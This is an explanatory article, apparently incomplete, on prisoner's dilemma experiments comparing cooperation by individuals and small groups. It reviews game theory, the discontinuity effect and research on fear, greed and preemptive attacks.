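# Do organisations cooperate less than individuals? Evidence from prisoner's dilemma experiments

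## The prisoner's dilemma and how individuals play it

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The game is the simplest case of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act selfishly. Two firms that could both keep their prices high are in roughly this position, as are two fishing fleets that share a stock of fish.

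People who play the prisoner's dilemma for money in laboratories cooperate more often than self-interest predicts. Small groups that must make one joint choice have often cooperated less than individuals do, a finding that psychologists call the discontinuity effect. Firms and governments also consist of many people and act as one party, so organisations in general may be less cooperative than the people in them. Judging whether they are requires knowing how cooperative individuals are and what self-interest predicts, which depends on how often the players meet.

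### The payoffs of a single round

The following payoffs come from experiments that compare teams with individuals. The amounts are in experimental currency, which the experimenters convert into real money at the end. The first number in each cell is player A's earnings, and the second is player B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 105, 105 | 5, 175 |
| **A defects** | 175, 5 | 75, 75 |

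If B cooperates, A earns 105 by cooperating and 175 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 5 by cooperating and 75 by defecting. A earns 70 more by defecting whatever B does, so game theorists call defection A's dominant choice. B faces the same payoffs, and if both players defect, each earns 75 instead of the 105 they would have earned by both cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

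The table can also be read as a choice about whether to give a gift. Whatever B does, A gives up 70 by cooperating and adds 100 to B's earnings. Joint earnings are 150 if nobody cooperates, 180 if one player does and 210 if both do. A player who valued each unit of the other player's earnings at more than 0.7 of a unit of their own would therefore cooperate, and it would not be a mistake.

The prediction that players will defect comes from the *homo economicus* model, in which a decision-maker reasons correctly and cares only about their own material payoff. If someone cooperates in a single-round game, the model is wrong about that person, but their cooperation doesn't show whether they cared about something besides money or reasoned badly.

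### Playing more than once

Economists call one round a stage game and the whole series of rounds against the same opponent a supergame. In a finitely repeated game, both players know the number of rounds in advance. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, two players who always cooperate earn 1,050 each and two who always defect earn 750 each, so a partner's willingness to cooperate seems valuable.

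Two players of the *homo economicus* type who know the game lasts ten rounds will defect in every round. No round follows the tenth, so both defect in it, just as they would in a single game. Both foresee this in round nine, and since nothing they do then can change round ten, they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round eight and so on back to the first round. David Kreps and colleagues state in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that defecting at every stage is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The reasoning depends on demanding assumptions about the players. Each must be selfish and logical, be sure that the other is too, and be sure that the other is sure of it in turn.

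Things change when nobody knows which round will be the last. In an indefinitely repeated game, another round follows each round with a fixed probability, usually written δ. Suppose that the opponent plays the "grim trigger" strategy, which means cooperating until the other player defects once and defecting for ever after. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, work out the best reply for a similar set of payoffs, and their method carries over to the table above. A player who always cooperates can expect

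105 + 105δ + 105δ² + … = 105 / (1 − δ)

and a player who defects from the first round on can expect

175 + 75δ + 75δ² + … = 175 + 75δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) gives 105 for cooperation and 175 − 100δ for defection, so cooperation earns more whenever δ is above 0.7. With δ at 0.9, which gives ten rounds on average, cooperation earns 1,050 and defection earns 850. Two grim-trigger players then have no reason to defect, so their cooperation in every round is a Nash equilibrium. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by cooperating with an opponent who always defects.

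For this reason, "more cooperative than Nash predicts" has a clear meaning only when the game lasts one round or a known number of rounds. The Nash prediction is then no cooperation, so any cooperation exceeds it. When the game repeats indefinitely and δ is high, any level of cooperation from none to full is consistent with equilibrium. If individuals cooperated in 60% of rounds in such a game and groups in 40%, the groups would have cooperated less, but we could not conclude that they were closer to equilibrium.

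### How often individuals cooperate

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first experiment in 1950, a small one with two economists as the players, who cooperated more than theory predicted. Cooperation rates have varied widely in the hundreds of experiments since. In David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of 37 studies of social dilemma experiments, the cooperation rate averaged 47.4% and ranged from 5% to 96.9%.

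Much of that spread comes from the payoffs. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had people play once, in four versions of the game that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. As that payoff rose, cooperation increased from 23% to 60%, and participants expected more cooperation from others. In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and separated the risk of cooperating alone from the temptation to defect against a cooperator. Risk best explained the differences in cooperation among one-shot games, while temptation best explained those among finitely repeated games. In the table above, the loss from cooperating with a defector (75 down to 5) and the gain from defecting against a cooperator (105 up to 175) are both 70, so we cannot tell from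 behaviour under those payoffs alone which matters more to a player.

*Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) reports the most useful experiment here because it compares one-shot and repeated play with the same payoffs. Each player got 800 points if both cooperated and 350 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 1,000 and the cooperator nothing. More points meant a better chance of winning a one-dollar prize after each round. Forty students at the University of Iowa played 20 single rounds, each against a new, anonymous opponent, in an order that prevented their choices from affecting the people they would meet later. They cooperated 38% of the time in the first ten rounds and 22% in the last ten. Another 30 students played ten single rounds for practice, then two ten-round games, each against one opponent. They cooperated 52% of the time in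 the first game and 57% in the second.

The last round of a repeated game is much like a single game, because the partners have no more rounds to play together. In the last round of these ten-round games, almost 25% of choices were still cooperative, close to the 22% among experienced one-shot players. The experiment suggests that some cooperation does not depend on a future with the same partner, and that a larger amount does.

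Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 participants, including data from Cooper and colleagues, and ran a new experiment with games of four and eight rounds. In the new experiment's first game, between 44% and 57% of participants cooperated in the opening round, depending on the payoffs and the length of the game, and between 14% and 26% cooperated in the last round. Last-round cooperation fell to 9% or less by the thirtieth game, so any comparison depends partly on how much practice people have had.

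Across the five earlier experiments, people cooperated more in longer games. Embrey and colleagues argue that longer games make cooperation less risky, which explains the pattern better than the difficulty of reasoning backwards through many rounds. In their calculation, a player chooses between grim trigger and always defecting, and believes the opponent has picked one of the same two plans. With the 105/75 table and ten rounds, grim trigger is the better plan if the chance that the opponent also plays it is above about 26%. With four rounds the chance must be above about 78%, and with two rounds grim trigger is never better. When the researchers compared a four-round game with an eight-round game whose payoffs kept this threshold the same, first-round cooperation was about 49% in both over the first fifteen games. The calculation leaves out the plan most people come to adopt, which is to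 cooperate for a while and defect near the end, so it does not overturn backward induction.

### Why they cooperate

Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which can all be true of different people in the same room.

- **Concern for others.** Some people value the other player's earnings, or get satisfaction from cooperating or from an outcome that is good for both. For them the money in the table is only part of the payoff.
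- **Conditional cooperation.** Many people cooperate if they expect the other player to do so and stop when the other lets them down. An essay on laboratory economics in the French review La Vie des idées describes them as the largest type in games with several contributors, between a minority who give nearly everything and a minority who give nothing.
- **Reputation.** A selfish player may cooperate early on to look like a conditional cooperator and keep a profitable partnership going. Kreps and colleagues showed that a small doubt about the opponent's type can be enough to make this worthwhile in a finitely repeated game.
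- **Error.** Some players misunderstand the game or do not work out what pays best.

Reputation cannot explain cooperation between strangers who meet once, and Cooper and colleagues found that the reputation model also fits the ten-round games poorly. Under the version they tested, cooperation should have started near 70% and dropped below 10% by round five. It stayed above 50% through round nine, and only 3 of 30 pairs behaved as the model requires. A fixed taste for cooperation did not fit well either. Five of the 40 one-shot players cooperated in more than half of their last ten rounds, and only one did so every time.

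To tell such motives apart, Chakraborty (2023), in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students at the University of British Columbia play five-round games in which the stakes shrank each round. In the steepest version they fell by three quarters each time, so by round five a player who cooperated with a cooperator gave up less than one Canadian cent. A selfish player should still defect. The smaller stakes also make no difference to the last-round choice of a player who weighs the partner's money against their own, because both amounts have shrunk in proportion. But a player who likes the outcome in which both cooperate has more reason to cooperate when doing so gives up less money, and final-round cooperation was indeed higher where the stakes had shrunk more.

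From the full pattern of choices, Chakraborty estimated that 40–49% of participants were selfish, 36–45% sought the efficient outcome of mutual cooperation, and 6–20% were altruistic, meaning they valued their partner's earnings. Only 1–4% cooperated out of duty, regardless of the partner. "Selfish" describes a motive here, so a selfish player may well cooperate in early rounds for the sake of later ones. The shares also depend on which types the researcher includes in the model. They still help to explain why so few people cooperate unconditionally, because those who want mutual cooperation gain nothing by cooperating with a defector.

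People can show concern for others even when cooperation brings no joint gain. In *Unrewarded Cooperation*, Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025) put 98 online participants into groups of seven. Defectors received a guaranteed sum. Cooperators received the same sum if at least four of the seven cooperated, and less if not. This was not a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperation could never earn anyone extra, but people still cooperated in 62% of rounds. They most likely wanted to protect others who might cooperate and receive less. But doubling the sum cut cooperation from 70% to 44%, which the standard model of such concern does not explain.

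Mistakes are harder to identify when two people play each other, because almost any choice makes sense under some belief about the opponent. Duffy and colleagues removed this uncertainty by having people play indefinitely repeated games against a computer. They told participants that it followed grim trigger, which means it would cooperate until they defected and then defect for good. With a continuation probability of 0.1, the best choice is to defect, and there was no human partner to be kind to. Even so, 10% of students in the main laboratory sample and 26% of a sample of online workers cooperated in the first round. At 0.7, the best choice is to cooperate, but about a quarter of each sample defected. Roughly half cooperated at least once after their own defection had triggered the computer's permanent defection, which could only lose them money.

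Players thus both cooperate and defect by mistake, and mistakes probably explain some of the cooperation in one-shot games. If groups cooperate less than individuals in a single round, they may be less generous, or they may just make fewer mistakes.

### Three different comparisons

The claim that groups cooperate less than individuals can mean several things, and people often confuse them.

Cooperation may depend on the number of players in a game. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had groups of two, three, four, six or nine people play an indefinitely repeated dilemma. They kept the payoffs the same for the outcomes in which everybody cooperates, everybody defects, or one person does the opposite of all the rest, so that cooperation was equally easy to sustain in theory at every group size. Cooperation fell as the number of players rose. They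 attribute the fall to uncertainty, since it is riskier to count on eight strangers than on one. Results from related games are mixed, and in some experiments where people pay into a common pot, larger groups contribute more. In all of this work, each person decides alone, only for themselves, and keeps their own earnings, so the results don't show what happens when several people have to make a decision together.

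Experiments on the discontinuity effect keep the game at two players but replace each individual player with a group. For example, three people might act as player A and three others as player B. Each side must agree on one choice, and its members share what that choice earns. In research on joint decisions, "group" and "team" usually mean two or more people who make one choice together and share its result.

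An organisation, such as a firm, is a lasting body with roles, rules and delegated authority. Its decisions can bind members who had no say in them, and the manager who makes a decision may earn the same salary whether or not the other side cooperates. Most of the experiments study small groups of students who met a few minutes earlier and have to agree on a choice, without any of this structure. Evidence from firms and the people who run them is needed to tell whether the students' behaviour carries over to firms.

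## Experiments comparing groups with individuals

From 1985, the American psychologists Chester Insko and John Schopler and their colleagues published a series of experiments in which individuals and small groups played the same prisoner's dilemma. The groups defected far more often. John Thibaut, another psychologist, called this a discontinuity effect because the hostility between groups contrasted so sharply with the friendliness of their members. Psychologists in this field usually say that a player "competes" when it makes the choice economists call defecting.

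### The procedure

The standard version of the experiment comes from a 1990 paper by Insko, Schopler and colleagues. Takemura and Yuki repeated it with students at Hokkaido University, and their paper *Are Japanese Groups More Competitive than Japanese Individuals?* describes each step.

Each student receives an ID number and draws a slip of paper that assigns them to one of two rooms. Each room holds three students in the group condition and one in the individual condition. Neither side can see into the other's room. The experimenter explains the payoffs, checks with a short quiz that everyone understands them, and runs a practice round. The experimenter refers to "Group A" and "Group B" and avoids the words "team", "cooperation" and "competition".

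1. Both sides turn over a sheet with the payoffs and have 20 seconds to think. Members of a group can talk to each other during this time.
2. The two sides meet for 15 seconds at a table outside the rooms. Individuals go in person, while a group sends one member and can send a different one each time. They can propose or promise anything, but nothing they say is binding.
3. Everyone returns to their room and has 20 seconds to write down a decision. The members of a group must all agree on it.
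4. The experimenter collects the two decisions, works out the earnings and tells both sides the result.

Two groups in the Japanese experiment played for payoffs like these, in yen.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 369, 369 | 123, 492 |
| **A defects** | 492, 123 | 246, 246 |

The amounts changed from round to round, but the four payoffs were always in the ratio 4:3:2:1. Individuals played for a third of the groups' amounts. Since the three members of a group shared what it earned, each person had the same money at stake in both conditions. Defecting earned a person 41 yen (about 33 US cents) more than cooperating, whatever the other side did.

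This matching rules out the explanation that groups defect because each member has more to gain. The two situations still differ, because a group's choice also affects the member's two partners and three people on the other side instead of one. If someone values every other person's earnings equally, at some fraction *w* of their own, the difference makes cooperation more attractive in a group. As an individual, this person gives up 41 yen by cooperating and adds 82 yen to the opponent's earnings, so cooperation is worthwhile if *w* is above 0.5. In a group, cooperation costs the person 41 yen and the two partners 82 yen in total, and it adds 246 yen to the other side's earnings. It is then worthwhile if 246*w* is greater than 41 + 82*w*, or *w* is above 0.25. If groups nevertheless cooperate less, their members must care less about the other group than about their own, or something other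 than concern for earnings must affect their choices.

The standard experiment has ten rounds, but the experimenter leads the students to expect more, so they do not know which round is the last. This makes it closer to an indefinitely repeated game than to a finite one. If payoffs are in the ratio 4:3:2:1 and δ is the chance of another round, the grim-trigger calculation gives 3 for cooperation and 4 − 2δ for defection, so selfish players can sustain cooperation if they believe δ is above one half. The students never learned the value of δ, so a higher defection rate does not show that groups are closer to equilibrium.

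### How large the gap is

In the 1990 experiment, individuals defected in 5% of their choices and groups in 51%. Takemura and Yuki collected defection rates from the paper on this experiment and six others by Insko, Schopler and their co-workers, all based on American participants.

| Year and experiment | Individuals' defection rate | Groups' defection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, first experiment, men | 29% | 66% |
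| 1985, first experiment, women | 28% | 75% |
| 1985, second experiment, men | 26% | 64% |
| 1985, second experiment, women | 24% | 44% |
| 1987 | 7% | 53% |
| 1988 | 15% | 50% |
| 1990 | 5% | 51% |
| 1991, first experiment | 9% | 44% |
| 1991, second experiment | 8% | 28% |
| 1994 | 4% | 49% |
| 1998, first experiment | 9% | 28% |
| 1998, second experiment | 10% | 55% |

Groups defected more than individuals in all twelve comparisons, by between 19 and 47 percentage points. Without the 1990 experiment, the average defection rate was 15% for individuals and 51% for groups.

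Individuals cooperated unusually often in the Insko and Schopler experiments, about 85% of the time. The average in Sally's meta-analysis of social dilemma experiments was 47%, and students in Cooper and colleagues' ten-round games cooperated 52–57% of the time. The groups, at about 49%, cooperated roughly as often as individuals do in those other experiments. This comparison is loose because the payoffs differ. The individuals in the Insko and Schopler experiments also met face to face before every decision, while Cooper and colleagues' players were anonymous. Part of the gap between individuals and groups may therefore arise because a short conversation makes two individuals very cooperative but has less effect on two groups.

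*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003), a meta-analysis of 130 comparisons between individuals and groups, found that groups were generally more competitive. The comparisons came from 48 experiments, so many share participants or a laboratory and don't count as 130 separate confirmations. Insko and Schopler were also among the review's five authors, which makes replications by other researchers especially valuable.

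Experiments measure behaviour differently, so meta-analyses usually put them on a common scale by dividing the gap between groups and individuals by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary within each condition. In the Japanese experiment, individuals defected in 26% of choices and groups in 50%, a gap of 24 points. The standard deviation among sessions of the same kind was about 26 points, which gives an effect size of about 0.9. Psychologists would call that large. If the rates in each condition follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen session between groups would show more defection than a randomly chosen session between individuals about three times out of four.

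### When the gap is larger

Wildschut and colleagues identified four conditions under which the gap between groups and individuals is larger:

- the experimenter does not make the opponent reciprocate, and either leaves it free to choose or has it always cooperate
- the members of a group make one joint decision instead of deciding separately
- the two sides can communicate freely
- the conflict of interest between them is severe

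Each condition was related to the size of the gap even after accounting for the other three. But the experiments being compared may have differed in other ways too, so experiments that vary one condition at a time provide firmer evidence.

Several such experiments have studied reciprocation. *War and Peace* (Cohen and Insko, 2008) describes one from 1998 in which groups played 15 rounds. Some faced another ordinary group, and others faced confederates of the experimenter who played tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the participants' previous choice. Groups cooperated 72% of the time against ordinary groups and 92% against tit-for-tat, about the same as the 91% for individuals in the table above. In another experiment from that paper, the two sides took turns choosing first, and the second side learned the first side's choice before making its own. Groups cooperated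 76% of the time under this rule and 45% when both sides chose at once.

Merely expecting more rounds can make groups cooperate more. In a 2001 experiment that Cohen and Insko also describe, groups that expected a single round cooperated 44% of the time and groups that expected several cooperated 72% of the time, although all of them played only one. Groups therefore respond to the future consequences of their choices, and a critic could say that the standard experiment makes those consequences too hard to see. *Better to be safe than to be sorry* (Lodewijkx, Rabbie and Visser, 2006) argues along these lines that cautious reciprocation eliminates the discontinuity effect.

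Reciprocation works less well when players cannot be sure what the other side meant to do. In *Coping with noise in social dilemmas* (Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues, 2017), 294 students in Amsterdam played 35 rounds against a computer program that they believed was a person. In each round, each side had ten coins and chose how many to give to the other side, for whom they were worth twice as much. Some students played for themselves. Others believed that they represented a team from their university against a team from another university, and that their decisions would determine the whole team's reward. The program gave six coins in the first round, and after that it gave as many as the student had given in the previous round.

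Representatives gave slightly less than individuals in the first round, before anyone could have seen this pattern, but both gave an average of about 6.1 coins over the remaining rounds. In another version, the computer removed three coins from one side's gift in every fourth round, and the recipient could not tell whether a small gift was intended. Individuals then gave an average of 5.8 coins and representatives 5.0. Representatives were less inclined to see the other side as well-meaning, and students with a kinder view of the other side coped better with the errors. The representatives made their decisions alone, so the experiment concerns acting on behalf of a group more than deciding as a group.

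The importance of a joint decision is harder to determine, because members who decide together both hear each other's arguments and learn how the others want to decide. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, separated some of these elements in an experiment with 236 women at the University of Southampton. Every participant sat in her own cubicle, talked for a minute by video link to a person on the other side, and made her own choice in a single round. In the group condition, she belonged to a group of three that would share its earnings. When participants expected to discuss their choices afterwards with the others on their side, individuals defected in 14% of cases and group members in 50%. When they expected their choices to remain private, the rates were 17% and 26%, which was not a statistically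 significant difference. Sharing the money was therefore not enough to produce a clear gap. Members' preferences are also visible to their group in the standard procedure, where anyone who wants to cooperate has to say so in front of the other two.

Even without any discussion, people can defect more often when they believe they are voting in a group that faces another group. In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, Wildschut and Insko (2025) told some of their 398 students, also at Southampton, that they belonged to a group of about ten whose choice would depend on a majority vote. These students never spoke to the rest of their group, and the experimenters did not count the votes. The payoffs had the same 4:3:2:1 ratio as in the Japanese experiment, and each person played one round without any contact with the other side. Individuals defected in 43% of cases and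 group members in 69%.

The same two experiments may help explain why free communication widens the gap. Individuals at Southampton defected in 43% of cases without talking to their opponent and in 14–17% of cases after a minute's conversation. The experiments took place years apart and differed in other ways, but these figures fit with individuals using conversation to reach agreements that they then keep. Groups can have the same conversation through a representative, but it may persuade them less because they trust the other side less, or they may be more willing to break a promise. In most experiments by economists, players are anonymous and don't talk, so the meta-analysis gives reason to expect a smaller gap there.

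A conflict of interest is severe when what is good for one side tends to be bad for the other. In the gift version of the dilemma, a side that cooperates under the Japanese payoffs gives up 1 unit for every 2 that the other side receives. Under the 105/75 payoffs from the previous section, it gives up 1.4 units for every 2, so the conflict is more severe. Schopler, Insko and colleagues (2001), in *When groups are more competitive than individuals*, varied the severity of the conflict within a single experiment. As the conflict became more severe, groups defected more, but individuals did not. The increase was greater for groups of women than for groups of men. These results directly support the meta-analysis. They also mean that no single number can describe how much less cooperative groups are, because the difference depends on the payoffs the experimenter chooses.

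### Other countries and group sizes

Takemura and Yuki tested whether the effect was limited to the United States. Psychologists had long described East Asian societies as collectivist, meaning that people there put the group's interests first and tend to distrust outsiders. If that were right, the gap between groups and individuals should be larger in Japan. The 160 students, 134 of them men, made up 26 pairs of individuals and 18 pairs of groups. Groups defected more than individuals in each of the ten rounds, and the difference did not change significantly over time.

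In Takemura and Yuki's experiment, Japanese groups defected in 50% of their choices, 24 percentage points more than Japanese individuals. The gap was smaller than in most of the American experiments because Japanese individuals defected more than most American ones, while the groups' rate was almost exactly the American average. Takemura and Yuki suggest that people in Japan trust complete strangers less because they rely more on long-standing relationships. They could not test the difference between the countries statistically, since most of the American papers did not report how much their results varied. Their experiment does show that a different team could reproduce the effect in a different culture. An earlier comparison also found it in both the United States and the Netherlands.

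The standard experiment has three people on each side, but McGlynn and Harding (2009), in *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions*, varied the size of the group. They recruited 487 students and had individuals play ten rounds against either another individual or a group of two to eight people. Two individuals cooperated more with each other than an individual and a group did. The size of the group made no difference, and groups of two behaved like larger ones.

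Adding members to one player therefore differs from adding more independent players, and it was the addition of independent players that reduced cooperation in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment. McGlynn and Harding's result also fits poorly with the idea that a crowd makes people aggressive, because two people are too few to be a crowd. However, the result tells us little about large organisations, because a company with eight thousand employees can't make decisions the way eight students can, by all talking to each other for a few minutes.

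Because these games always had an individual on one side, they leave unclear whether the change comes from being in a group or from facing one. McGlynn and Harding asked about expectations before play began and found that the individuals and the groups distrusted each other. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* describes an experiment that separated the two sources by applying a majority vote to both sides, only one or neither. The rest of its title indicates that both matter. This complicates any attempt to measure how cooperative groups are in themselves, because when two groups meet, each also faces a less trusted kind of opponent than an individual.

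In most of the experiments the two sides are equally powerful, which firms and governments seldom are. Wildschut and Insko therefore ran further versions of their single-round experiment in which one side had more control over its own payoff or over the other side's. Across these versions, individuals defected in about 69% of cases and group members in about 76%. This 7-point gap is smaller than the 26-point gap under equal power, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. Wildschut and Insko conclude that the effect extends to unequal power, but acknowledge that their experiment might have been too small to detect a modest change. The more powerful side defected more often than the weaker one, whether it was an individual or a group.

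### Other games

*Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Insko, Schopler and colleagues, 1994) compared a dilemma between three individuals with one between three groups, and the groups were more competitive by as large a margin as in the two-player game. A second experiment used two games designed for conflicts between teams, the intergroup public goods game and the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, and groups were again more competitive. The researchers also recorded the two sides' discussions, and those between groups contained more remarks about fear of the other side and about exploiting it.

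A table of payoffs might lead people to treat the situation as a contest, but groups also cooperate less than individuals without one. Schopler and colleagues had two sides make origami products, with incentives that mixed shared and opposed interests. The gap between groups and individuals did not differ significantly from the gap in a game with a payoff table. Insko and his co-workers also found the gap outside the laboratory, in diaries in which people recorded their daily dealings with other individuals and groups. But the diarists chose their own encounters, so hostile meetings between groups may have arisen from more serious disputes.

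The difference between groups and individuals can disappear when the payoffs give both sides a good reason to coordinate. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes* (Wolf, Insko and colleagues, 2008) compared the prisoner's dilemma with three other games. One was Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. The others were Leader and Battle of the Sexes, in which the sides do well by coordinating their choices but disagree over who should get the larger share. Groups were more competitive than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken. In Leader and Battle of the Sexes, both groups and individuals took turns getting the better outcome, with no significant difference between them. Participants in those two games still saw themselves as members of two groups, so a sense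 of "us" and "them" was not enough to make them compete.

Wolf and colleagues then ran Chicken with two different payoffs for mutual defection. When that payoff was very low, the gap between groups and individuals disappeared. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers will not attack each other because both would be ruined. On this account, groups care about doing better than the other side but hold back when pursuing that advantage threatens their own earnings.

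Waichman and von Blanckenburg (2020), in *Is there no "I" in "Team"?*, also found no detectable difference between individuals and teams, this time in a standard Cournot duopoly. In this game, two firms each decide how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Both would earn more if both produced less, but each could then gain by producing more, so the game closely resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Individuals and teams both produced about as much as the Nash equilibrium predicts. The individuals therefore cooperated so little that the teams could hardly have cooperated less.

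These results broadly fit the claim that groups are more competitive than individuals when both sides benefit from mutual cooperation but either can gain at the other's expense by defecting. Some researchers conclude from this that groups and individuals should be equally competitive in a zero-sum negotiation, where every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart report this argument, but they also mention an experiment that found groups more competitive in a zero-sum negotiation.

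### Limits of the design

Nearly all participants in these experiments were university students, often from one university and sometimes of one sex. The experiments also produced fewer independent observations than they had students. Six people who play as two groups influence each other throughout a session, so Takemura and Yuki had to count them as one observation, and their 160 students yielded 44 observations. Wildschut and Insko's experiment, with 398 students, was larger than all but one of the 48 experiments in the meta-analysis.

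The stakes were also small. A Japanese student who cooperated instead of defecting gave up about 33 cents per round, and people might behave differently if their jobs or savings depended on the choice. Schopler, Insko and colleagues (1991) varied the size of the payoffs as part of three studies that extended the standard format. The two 1991 rows in the table above come from these studies, and groups still defected more than individuals in both. But laboratories can only test stakes that they can afford to pay.

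The groups were newly formed and had less than a minute per round to reach a decision. Takemura and Yuki ask what would happen if the players were friends or acquaintances, or if group members could get to know each other first. An organisation has had time to develop rules and to learn which promises its partners keep. Other differences may make an organisation less cooperative than a group of three students. Its managers may answer to shareholders, for example. We can't tell from the experiments which of these differences matters more.

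The standard procedure also gives each group only one opponent, so a group whose relationship goes wrong early cannot start again with another. In Japan, ten rounds were not enough to close the gap, but all ten were against the same opponent. In later experiments, groups that faced a series of opponents eventually cooperated more than individuals.

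## Experiments on why groups defect more

Psychologists have proposed two kinds of explanation for the discontinuity effect. One is that groups have stronger motives to defect than individuals do, because they trust other groups less and are more willing to exploit them. The other is that people who can discuss the game with partners understand it better, so they notice sooner that defecting pays more. If groups defect out of distrust, reassuring them about the other group's intentions should make them more cooperative, but if they defect because they reason better, reassurance should make no difference in a single round. Only different payoffs or the prospect of further rounds would then lead them to cooperate.

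### Fear and greed

The explanation based on motives distinguishes fear from greed. In the 4:3:2:1 game, a fearful player expects the other side to defect and defects to avoid exploitation, hoping to earn 2 instead of 1. A greedy player expects the other side to cooperate and defects to take advantage of it, hoping to earn 4 instead of 3. An observer can't tell from the defection alone which motive was behind it.

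The 1990 paper by Insko, Schopler and colleagues, the source of the standard procedure, also describes a way to separate fear from greed. Some participants could also withdraw and receive an intermediate payoff whatever the other side did. Suppose withdrawing pays 2.5 in the 4:3:2:1 game. A player who is sure the other side will defect does best to withdraw, because defecting pays 2 and cooperating pays 1. A player who is sure the other side will cooperate has no reason to withdraw, because defecting pays 4 and cooperating pays 3. If the other side cooperates with probability *p* and otherwise defects, defecting pays 2 + 2*p* on average, which is more than 2.5 when *p* is above 0.25. A player who withdraws is therefore probably afraid, while one who defects probably sees a fair chance of exploiting the other side.

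Groups withdrew more often than individuals, as the fear explanation predicts. They also defected more often, which fear does not explain, because they could have protected themselves by withdrawing. The same paper reports that groups cooperated less the more their members talked about distrusting the other group. This correlation is weaker evidence, because a group may talk about distrust after the other group has defected.

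In later research with the three-choice game, preventing the two sides from talking to each other reduced cooperation and increased withdrawal more among individuals than among groups. Two individuals who can't reach an agreement thus tend to play safe, while groups are more willing to try for the highest payoff.

Participants' answers suggest greed more than fear as the reason groups defect more. In the Southampton experiment on power, Wildschut and Insko asked students before they chose what they expected of the other side, and asked afterwards about their reasons. When the sides had equal power, group members expected no worse of their opponents than individuals did, but still defected more often. Across the whole experiment, group members gave slightly more weight to distrust than individuals did. The largest difference was in the wish to earn more than the other side. In the equal-power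 version, group members rated this reason 4.41 on average on a seven-point scale, and individuals rated it 3.45.

In a statistical analysis, the wish to win accounted for part of the gap in defection between groups and individuals. Wildschut and Insko describe this evidence as suggestive, because they measured the wish but did not manipulate it. People who have just defected may also choose a reason that fits what they did.

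### Trustworthy opponents and preemptive attacks

Trusting an opponent should stop a group from defecting out of fear, but it also gives a greedy group its best opportunity to defect, since it can earn 4 only if the other side cooperates. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization*, Insko, Kirchner and colleagues (2005) call this the paradox of expected cooperation and test it in two experiments with a three-choice game.

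In one experiment, researchers varied how trustworthy the opponent appeared. Both groups and individuals cooperated more with trustworthy opponents, and neither defected significantly more than the other. They suggest that participants may have thought it unfair to exploit someone who deserved their trust.

In the other experiment, they varied whether the two sides belonged to the same category. Groups and individuals both cooperated more with an opponent from their own category, but groups also defected more against such an opponent. Cooperation and defection can both rise only if withdrawal falls, so a shared category seems to have made groups less cautious, leading some to cooperate and others to take advantage. Efforts to build trust may therefore work less well between groups than between individuals, because they reduce fear but not the temptation to defect.

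Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, used a game in which players have reason to fear the other side but gain nothing by exploiting it. Each person starts with 500 yen, and each side has a button. If neither side presses its button, everyone keeps the 500 yen. If one side presses, each of its members pays 100 yen and each person on the other side loses 400 yen. If both press, only the faster press counts.

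A side earns more by not pressing the button if its opponent doesn't press either, so the only material reason to press is the expectation that the opponent will. If the probability of that is *q* and both sides are equally fast, pressing pays 400 − 150*q* yen on average and not pressing pays 500 − 400*q*, so attacking pays more when *q* is above 0.4. Spite plays little part in this game. In an earlier experiment that Mifune and colleagues describe, nearly half the participants attacked opponents who could attack them, but only one in 26 attacked an opponent who could not.

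Mifune and colleagues had 399 students in Japan play the game once, either alone or in groups of three that had five minutes to talk. They expected both individuals and groups to attack more often when facing a group. The attack rates below are calculated from the test statistics they report for 50 observations in each condition.

| Attacking side | Opponent | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Individual | 42% |
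| Individual | Group | 34% |
| Group | Individual | 72% |
| Group | Group | 44% |

Contrary to the prediction, individuals did not attack groups more than they attacked other individuals, and groups attacked each other about as often as individuals did. Only groups that faced a single person attacked more often. Mifune and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A group of three stood to lose 1,200 yen in total and the individual only 400, so the individual may have looked unusually dangerous to the group. Or the groups may have wrongly assumed that a lone opponent would be frightened enough to strike first.

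The researchers also point out that the game has two equilibria, one in which both sides attack and one in which neither does. Games with several equilibria, such as Leader and Battle of the Sexes in the previous section, have often produced no discontinuity effect. Another possibility is that people fear groups because they expect them to be greedy. A group gains nothing by starting a fight in this game, so its opponents may have had no special reason to worry. This remains a guess because the experimenters did not ask the players what they expected, but fear of groups evidently does not appear in every conflict.

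### Anonymity

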